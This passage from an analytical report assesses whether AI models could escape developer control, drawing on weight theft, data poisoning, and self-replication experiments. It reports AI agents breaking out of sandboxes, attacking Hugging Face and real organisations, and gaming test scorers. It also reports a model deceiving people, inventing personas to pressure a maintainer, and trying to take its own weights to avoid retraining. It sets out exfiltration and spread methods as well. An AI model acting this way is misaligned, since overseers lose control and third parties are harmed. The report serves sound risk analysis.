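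The leading developers of closed models guard their weights more closely. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting, cites two people familiar with the matter who place OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of five security levels on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level can repel ordinary attacks but is exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection. Anthropic conceded that it needs to invest more to withstand advanced state attackers, and this admission is better evidence than an exact rating from two anonymous sources.

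One defence against the theft of a model's weights is to limit outgoing traffic from the machines that store them. If a developer caps that traffic at one megabit per second, a thief needs about 93 days to send out a one-terabyte file. Brown and colleagues studied in 2026 how much compression weakens this defence. A thief can compress the weights much further than ordinary users can, because ordinary users want a compressed model that runs quickly, while a thief can tolerate slow decompression afterwards. Shrinking the file to a sixteenth of its size cuts the 93 days to about six, which leaves the developer much less time to notice the theft.

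Companies other than the developer may also hold a model's weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that stores models and datasets for its customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks detected unauthorized use of its internal credentials. At first it found no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, the intruders got into its development machines after a security incident at an outside cloud provider. On 10 November, Fireworks confirmed that they had accessed some customers' secrets and datasets, as well as incomplete model weights.

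An incomplete set of weights may well be useless, and the breach seems to have been linked to a trade in stolen access to AI models, whose customers want to use a model without paying for it. But the case shows that *n* in the formula has to count everyone who holds a copy. If each of thirty developers also gives its weights to three hosting companies, and every holder has the same 2 per cent chance of losing them, there are 120 holders and the chance of at least one loss in a year is 91 per cent.

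Theft doesn't always lead to wide copying. LLaMA's leaker made the model available to everyone, but an intelligence service that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret to preserve the advantage it gained. The service could use the model without the restrictions that the developer places on the public version, and its own employees might also leak the file.

### Hidden flaws in a model that many people use

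In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the text that a model learns from. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and used planted documents to teach them to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the input. About 250 documents were enough at all four sizes, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

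If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays roughly constant as models grow, larger models are no harder to poison, and anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages might manage it. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text. An attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would then have needed more than 5,000 for the largest.

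The models in the experiment were small by 2026 standards, though, and the gibberish they produced was harmless. The experiment didn't show that 250 documents could produce anything like a frontier model that works normally for a year and then sabotages hospital software.

A hidden flaw also leaves the weights where they are. If the developer hosts every copy, it can withdraw the model once it learns of the flaw, much as CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file. The flaw satisfies premise 1 only if other people already have the weights. In that case, the developer has no control over the copies, but anyone who knows the phrase has some control over all of them.

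Training can also produce unwanted behaviour without any attacker. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't certain, that this was a side effect of training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in their input. OpenAI had trained this model itself, whereas a hospital that downloads somebody else's model has much less information for working out what might be wrong with it.

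### The attack on Hugging Face

Breakouts matter to premise 1 mainly because they could release models that a developer has decided not to publish. The best-documented case began with tests of how well several OpenAI models could attack software. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first sent an unauthorised message to other agents on 12 May 2026, and the first unintended internet access came on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it didn't know how significant the earlier behaviour was. OpenAI had rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, and the agents regained internet access the same day. On 11 July they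 broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion, and the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster.

The alert came 8 days after the break-in and 54 days after the first unintended internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved those monitors with hindsight from this incident, so testing them on it probably overstates how well they work.

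Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the results. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent.

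METR and Redwood also looked for the agents' motives in their written reasoning. The most common was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents sought the solution to a particular task, and others sought credentials or computing resources that the group could share. Most of the agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but after reading about the test online they believed the scorer would reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

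The difficulty of the tasks seems to have mattered a great deal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Some agents refused to take part, but they were too few among 1,200 to make much difference. One noted that the others were breaking into real servers, called this unethical and left.

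OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights after the attack and reports no theft of model weights. No independent investigator has confirmed that none were stolen. Greenblatt explains that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the extent of the security breach.

### Agents that already had internet access

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

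These incidents resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using, and were not breakouts. The instructions told Claude that the machines had no internet access, but they had open access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. Anthropic says that Claude neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape.

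Detection took much longer at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, the day after it started looking. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that it had broken into a real company. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, but three models in three different scenarios are very little evidence for that. According to Hindustan Times, the company has since disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus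 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after its attempts to abort had failed.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Claude may attack real companies more often than this when it has an open connection and an obstacle that gives it a reason to look elsewhere, because many of the runs may have lacked one or both.

AISI had a similar problem in the same month, except that it had granted internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The worst case was the attempt to slip malware into an open-source project. The agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

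Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run. Mythos 5's rate is much higher than one in 23,500, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, and the team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence that any agent had tried to break out of its sandbox.

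| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did agents reach the internet? | They exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems | A mistake left access open | AISI granted access |
| Was it a breakout? | Yes | No | No |
| How long did detection take? | 8 days from the break-in, 54 from the first internet access | About three months for the earliest | Up to three days |
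| Did a model take its weights? | OpenAI reports no theft | Anthropic says no | AISI reports no attempt |

More disclosures followed in the autumn. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Google confirmed the hacks in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. The contractor Irregular was running the tests in both cases, as well as in Anthropic's first three incidents, so developers that look independent can evidently fail together if they share a contractor. Separately, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for Australian health statistics on 18 June. In September, the Australian prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

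One case comes closer to a second breakout, though the available account is second-hand. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian page relaying a story from the news site BleepingComputer, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server and reconnected to it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

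None of these later accounts describes a model that took its own weights.

### Lost control or careless security

The computer scientist Stuart Russell counts the July attack among "significant loss of control events", because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure as well as breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Transformer puts more weight on the AISI case, in which Mythos 5 deceived people even though Anthropic had trained it on principles under which Claude should basically never deceive anyone. In an internal review published in October, Anthropic also found it very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun, even by telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

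Security specialists tend to see the July attack as a familiar kind of security failure. Misra and Guerrero-Saade blamed lax security and negligence, and Misra added that no security engineer would have let such a system run. Guerrero-Saade has direct involvement with AI risk, since he sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, according to Gulf News. Schneier also calls the attack a major security failure, and he thinks OpenAI turned it into a publicity opportunity.

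But Schneier doesn't expect better security to solve the problem. He compares AI models to genies that grant a wish in a way the person didn't want. People always leave something out when they state a goal, so a capable enough system will keep finding methods nobody thought to forbid. He also thinks any attempt to control access to such systems is futile, because comparable open-weight models are so close behind. He wants governments to concentrate on defence instead.

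The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a middle position. In 2025 they argued that much would depend on the institutions that use AI. The Indian Express reports that they now admit companies have neglected basic controls more than the two had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They still don't think humans are losing control, because the agents were working on tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and the agents showed little sign of having lasting goals of their own. The newspaper suggests that a stronger claim would need evidence that agents pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly break through controls meant to contain them.

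The OpenAI case meets the last of these conditions at least in part, because the agents used several previously unknown vulnerabilities to get back onto the internet on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the system. Misra's phrase "extremely lax" therefore seems too harsh for the sandbox, but it is fair for the monitoring, which OpenAI already had and wasn't using on these tests. The Anthropic and AISI cases show that some models will attack real targets to finish an exercise. They are not evidence that agents can defeat containment, because nothing blocked the agents' access to the internet.

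The dispute about goals matters less for premise 1 than it seems. A model whose weights left the developer's servers because that helped it pass a test is just as far outside the developer's control as one that escaped because its goal was to be free. The negligence reading implies that the risk is easier to reduce than people feared, but that isn't very reassuring, because *p* depends on what developers actually do, and the least careful developer contributes the most to it.

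Both companies also point out that the models were running without the safeguards that protect the public versions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. But those instructions and that software are separate from the weights, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. The July tests may therefore be a better guide than ChatGPT to how a stolen model would behave.

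No agent is known to have stolen model weights, but that is only weak evidence that the agents in July couldn't have taken theirs. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent might escape by finding computing power at an outside provider. The agents in July had no obvious reason to do that. They were trying to learn how a scorer worked, and copying their weights to an outside data centre wouldn't have helped.

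## Whether an escaped model could keep itself running and spread

If one of the agents in July had copied its weights to an outside data centre, that would have been a full escape. But the copy would still have needed somebody's chips to run on, and the owner of those chips could have found and deleted it.

People who keep a model's file on their own disks satisfy premise 2 without the model doing anything. A model that has to keep itself running needs four things:

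- a machine with enough memory and computing power to run it
- a way to get onto other machines
- money to rent computing power, or a way to steal it
- a way to outlast the people who find and remove its copies

A small model can run on far more machines than a large one, but it is worse at getting into them and setting itself up. Much of the disagreement about self-replication is about whether any model is yet both small enough and capable enough to spread.

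### From METR's analysis to the first tests

METR published the first full analysis of the problem, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. It treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. In its main scenario, the agents earn money, for example by fraud, and spend it on chips to run more copies of themselves. METR's researchers saw no decisive barrier to rogue agents becoming very numerous, but they disagreed about how likely this was.

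It is hard to estimate how many copies of itself an escaped model could keep running on rented hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of one A100, a data-centre chip that can run a capable small model, at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy would therefore have to earn $24 to $48 a day to pay for itself. If each copy earned $100 a day from fraud, it could pay for itself and one more. But the copies would compete for the same victims, and banks would respond once the fraud became common. Growth would stop when the average copy earned only its rent, and nobody knows whether that would happen at a thousand copies or a million.

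The evidence about skill has changed a lot since METR wrote. In December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that two AI systems, built on freely available models from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves without human help. *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?*, a critical review, called the task rather trivial. The model only had to copy a running instance of itself to another file system, in roughly 30 steps of a kind language models do well.

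In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested the skills separately with RepliBench, a test suite that covers obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there for long periods. They concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components. UK AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power but weak at replicating and persisting, the skills that matter most for premise 2.

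Developers have meanwhile given this capability less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic used to list autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. The timing is awkward because experiments also began to combine the skills successfully in 2026, although one could defend the changes on the ground that replication does no damage by itself.

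### Palisade's hacked servers

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran their main experiment in containers, which are isolated environments that stand in for separate machines. In each run, an agent started in one container and had access to a second, which ran a web application where the researchers had planted a single security flaw. They told the agent to break in, find login details, and install a complete working model there, along with the software that turns it into an agent. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

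| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

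The Qwen models are open-weight, and the last number in each name is the number of weights in billions. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The 81 per cent is therefore how often a strong closed model can spread a weaker open one, and it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 can copy itself.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for a malign model, since whoever retrained it would probably have removed them. But the samples are only 36 and 48 runs, so the true rate behind each 33 per cent figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. It is too early to conclude that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B perform equally well.

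Even older models could break in easily, so nearly all the progress was in copying the model file and starting the copy up. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the model file in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied the file in 35 of 36 runs.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a new copy could go on to copy itself. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then spread to one in India. Each target had a different flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This was a single successful chain, and the paper gives no success rate for it. In a more controlled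 version with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first machine to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third.

A worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself) can spread even if most of its attempts fail, because it can try again. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes research on a self-sustaining AI worm in which a full attack succeeded about 37 per cent of the time. At that rate, five independent attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a defence that stops the first will often stop the others.

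The choice of targets is a bigger weakness in Palisade's experiment. The agents received the address of a machine with a powerful chip, an easily exploited flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where the flaw would expose them. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less scary at a company with even medium monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

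Watkins, one of the sceptics quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, stresses the size of a model's files. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Copying it takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, a modest speed for a data centre, and 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Either transfer could look suspicious on a monitored network.

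Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. However, that median includes many intrusions that are hard to notice, and a copy that keeps an expensive chip busy around the clock is conspicuous. O'Reilly's objection is convincing for well-run companies but less so for others, such as the two organisations that failed to notice Claude's break-ins.

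Palisade does not claim that its agents would have done any of this without instructions. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. The best-known contrary result comes from a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. So the motive seems to depend heavily on training and circumstances. Premise 2 doesn't require the model to have this motive, because a person can tell it to spread.

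### Fifteen television boxes

Servers with powerful chips are fairly scarce and their owners have reason to watch them, whereas cheap household gadgets are common and almost nobody watches them. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Amodei's September 2026 warning about a persistent botnet across "the entire internet" raised eyebrows among security specialists. His time frame of 6 to 12 months would end between March and September 2027.

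Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. On 12 October 2026, it published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which describes how such a botnet might spread. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the fullest account of the experiments.

The team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran one of Google's open-weight models, with 26 billion weights, across all of them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes 43 minutes and a 100,000-token job takes three days.

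Splitting one model across 15 boxes also makes it fragile. If each box is switched on and connected 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available 86 per cent of the time. If people unplug their boxes more often, so that each is available 95 per cent of the time, all 15 are available less than half the time. A practical worm would therefore need spare boxes or a smaller model.

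Another test measured whether a small model can get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B set up a working model server on eight of nine types of machine, from small hobbyist boards to Apple computers. When each generation passed the next one notes on what had worked, the model's success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report from volny.centrum.cz. This was a very simple kind of learning, since the model's weights didn't change, but a conventional worm can't do it.

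To test the full cycle, the team simulated eight Android devices in Google's cloud, put an agent on one and left it to spread. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. None of the other open-weight models completed the cycle on its own.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which take up more than a terabyte, too much to fit on the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each device it reached. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread, but a real worm of this kind would have no central server to shut down. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but didn't manage to do so effectively.

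The break-in step was trivial because the team had left an unprotected entry point on every device. Anthropic calls the result an "upper bound on real-world success", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). But some real devices are nearly as easy to break into. Volny.centrum.cz reports that some of the TV boxes in Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, left the factory with the same kind of entry point open.

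Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, based on two million devices and 15 devices per copy. The whole network would have no more computing power than 40 H100s, one of the main chips in AI data centres. Each copy would produce 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. The network would have far too little computing power to train a frontier model, and the estimate falls well short of evidence that agents could take over the internet.

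The post also forecasts that small models will reach the capability needed for autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that small replicators carrying their own weights would follow soon after. The trend line predicts only that a small model will match GLM-5.2's performance on this test, which would not prove that the model could find and break into real devices.

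By the end of October, no small model was publicly known to have completed the cycle by itself, so the forecast had not come true. Even if a small model passes the test in December, that will not show whether a replicator can work outside a laboratory, which is the more important part of the forecast.

Some sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating in the post. Freedom Bunker argues that Anthropic, which sells closed models, gains from making Chinese open-weight models look like malware. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The commercial interest is real, and a company can choose which experiments to run and how to describe them. But that doesn't explain away the results, and Palisade independently found that open-weight models can copy themselves.

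Criminals' known use of AI is some way behind what laboratory tests have shown. Security Affairs' *TuxBot v3* describes a botnet targeting household devices that somebody spent a year building, mostly with AI help. The AI introduced most of the bugs, and the system for breaking into devices didn't work in the version that researchers recovered.

### Copying the instructions and renting the model

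An agent can also spread without copying its model's weights. Its instructions, notes and tools fit in a few small files, which can direct a commercial model running in the provider's data centre. *personality self replicators* discusses agents of this kind.

Trend Micro found a real operation in which those files were very small. A Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini to run a small botnet in March and April 2026, and the complete instructions for controlling it were in three text files of about 5 kilobytes in total. The 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's experiment is more than 20 million times larger. A person ran this botnet, so it wasn't self-replicating, but he could rebuild it very quickly after a takedown.

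These agents solve the hardware problem by renting, which makes them much easier to cut off. Every request goes to the provider, which can close the account and stop every copy that uses it. According to longform.social, a paid model would be a point of failure for a worm, because AI companies would quickly detect and block instructions designed to get around their safeguards. Detection may be slower than that, since the logs from the Gemini case cover more than a month. But providers do act against misuse, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted over about eight months.

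If the provider closes one account, the agent or its owner can open another or buy stolen access elsewhere. The agent could also switch to an open-weight model on hijacked machines, where no provider can cut it off, but it would then need suitable machines, as GLM-5.2 and the Qwen models do. So the agents that are easiest to copy also depend most on companies that want to stop them.

### How fast copies could multiply

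Let *N* be the number of running copies. On average, each copy produces *b* new ones per day, and defenders remove a fraction *d* of the copies per day. Then

d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *d*)*N*, which gives *N*(*t*) = *N*(0) *e*^((*b* − *d*)*t*).

The population grows if *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks if it is smaller. If nobody removes any copies and the population doubles every three days, then *b* = ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.23 a day. For a population that starts with 100 machines, different removal rates give very different results:

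| Removal rate *d*, per day | Change in the population | Time from 100 to 1 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doubles every 3 days | 40 days |
| 0.05 | Doubles every 3.8 days | 51 days |
| 0.10 | Doubles every 5.3 days | 70 days |
| 0.18 | Doubles every 14 days | 180 days |
| 0.30 | Halves every 10 days | Never |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *b* for an AI worm on real devices. A doubling time of three days is compatible with Anthropic's tests, in which the smaller of two models took 28 to 51 hours to set up a copy. Combined with success rates of 45 to 84 per cent, that implies a doubling time of about 1.3 to 4 days, not counting the time needed to find and break into devices. The larger model took 71 to 150 hours to set up a copy.

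Defenders can make the population shrink without finding every copy. With *b* at 0.23, they need to reduce the average copy's lifetime to below about 4.3 days. That is hard to do on household devices, whose owners may not notice an infection for months.

A conventional worm can spread much faster, as the Mirai botnet did in 2016. Mirai infected home routers, cameras and similar devices, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, reports that it doubled every 76 minutes in its first hours and had infected over 65,000 devices by the end of the first day. That is a *b* of about 13 a day, nearly 60 times the value in the example. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, judges the threat that Anthropic describes less novel than it seems. The AI version would also spread more slowly than Mirai did.

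Mirai could also only infect a limited stock of devices. If it had kept doubling every 76 minutes, it would have grown from 65,000 devices to 600,000 in about four hours. It did pass 600,000 at its peak, but that was weeks later. Adding a limit of *K* vulnerable machines to the equation gives

d*N*/d*t* = *bN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *dN*.

As copies fill up the vulnerable machines, they find fewer new ones, and the population levels off at *K*(1 − *d*/*b*). With *b* = 0.23, *d* = 0.10 and two million vulnerable machines, it levels off at about 1.1 million and takes about 87 days to reach one million, instead of 70. With 50,000 vulnerable machines, it levels off at about 28,000.

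*K* depends on the model. For a model that needs a data-centre chip, *K* is the number of machines with such a chip that the model can reach and break into. Air and colleagues think that finding these machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A model small enough to run on TV boxes has millions of potential hosts, but no model that small has completed the cycle.

An adaptable worm could have a larger *K* than a conventional one and keep it for longer. Mirai tried a fixed set of methods, so a repair that blocked them protected the device. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and his team built a prototype AI worm in June 2026. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, he explains that such a worm can fit its attack to each device. Defenders therefore have to anticipate every weakness a device might have, including reused passwords and faulty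 settings. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, Schneier adds that owners can't patch many cheap devices and have to throw them away.

One figure for *d* comes from the clean-up of Mirai. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report, says that isolating infected customers' internet connections removed 92 per cent of infections in 14 days. At a constant rate, that is a *d* of about 0.18 a day. A worm that would otherwise take more than about 3.8 days to double would then shrink, but one that would otherwise double every three days would keep growing slowly. The effect depends heavily on how many internet providers take part. If they isolated only half of the infected machines, and the worm spread equally to both halves, the three-day worm would double about every four days.

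Chance matters most when there are few copies. If births and removals happen at random at these rates, a population that starts from one copy dies out with probability *d*/*b*, which is 43 per cent for *d* = 0.10. The probability falls to 1.5 per cent starting from five copies and is practically zero from 100. A single agent that escapes by accident could therefore easily disappear before anyone learns of it, but a population that a criminal starts on a hundred machines is very unlikely to die out by chance.

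The equation also assumes that every new copy comes from an existing one. Papernot points out that a human launches the worm, and a human can launch it again. If people start *m* copies a day and *d* is larger than *b*, the population settles at *m*/(*d* − *b*) instead of falling to zero. With ten launches a day and *d* at 0.30, that is about 145 running copies, a small population that would last as long as somebody kept the file and kept launching it.

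## How much damage copies of one model could do

A botnet of two million television boxes would have about as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips, so a model could spread widely and still do little harm. Premise 3, that the copies can do large damage, covers three claims: one copy might do great harm alone, many copies might do great harm together even if each does little, or one copy might help somebody build something worse, such as a weapon or a more capable model.

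| | One copy alone | Many copies together | One copy helping to build something worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Expert, at a task where one success does great harm | Moderate, if there are enough victims | Enough to correct the builder's mistakes |
| Computing power | A few good chips | Grows with the number of copies | Little for advice, thousands of chips to train a frontier model |
| Physical access | None for hacking, if the target is online | None for hacking, fraud or propaganda | A laboratory and materials for a biological weapon |
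| Time | Hours or days | Weeks or months, while defenders respond | Months or longer |

### Attacks on computer networks

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

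In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the true rate behind 3 out of 10 could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the improvement from three to six might be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

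UK AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The simulation is good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but it can't show whether the model would get caught. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 3 per cent chance of alerting somebody who then removed the intruder, a model that otherwise never failed would complete the attack 38 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent per step, it would complete the attack only 3 per cent of the time. AISI said in April that it would build simulations with active monitoring and real-time response, but by late November its blog listed no results from one.

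An attacker with a 3 per cent success rate has little chance of getting into one particular bank, but would break into about 30 of a thousand possible targets. However, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and a copy running on television boxes would need about eight years to produce that many. Even if the model only had to read nine-tenths of those tokens, and reading took no time, one attempt would last about ten months, so a large campaign at this level of skill would need data-centre chips.

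Criminals and spies already do a lot of damage with weaker models. Anthropic describes several people who used Claude and probably belonged to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

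People chose the targets in these operations, none of which used a Mythos-class model. Anthropic picked the cases because they were unusual, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI makes an attack succeed, but they show how one break-in can harm hundreds of organisations that depend on the same supplier.

Some sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so we can learn less from its launch about what would happen if anyone could download an equally capable model.

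### What NotPetya did without AI

Self-spreading code was very destructive long before people worried about AI worms. On 27 June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence released a program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself through company networks, using a Windows flaw and passwords it found on infected machines, and made the data on those machines unreadable.

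In a 2018 Wired article, the journalist Andy Greenberg reported a White House estimate that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. It recovered an essential database only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one of its servers before NotPetya reached it.

NotPetya could not develop new methods of attack, and three months before it spread, Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw it used. It still did more damage than any AI-assisted attack on record. Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars in losses is at least twenty times the damage NotPetya did.

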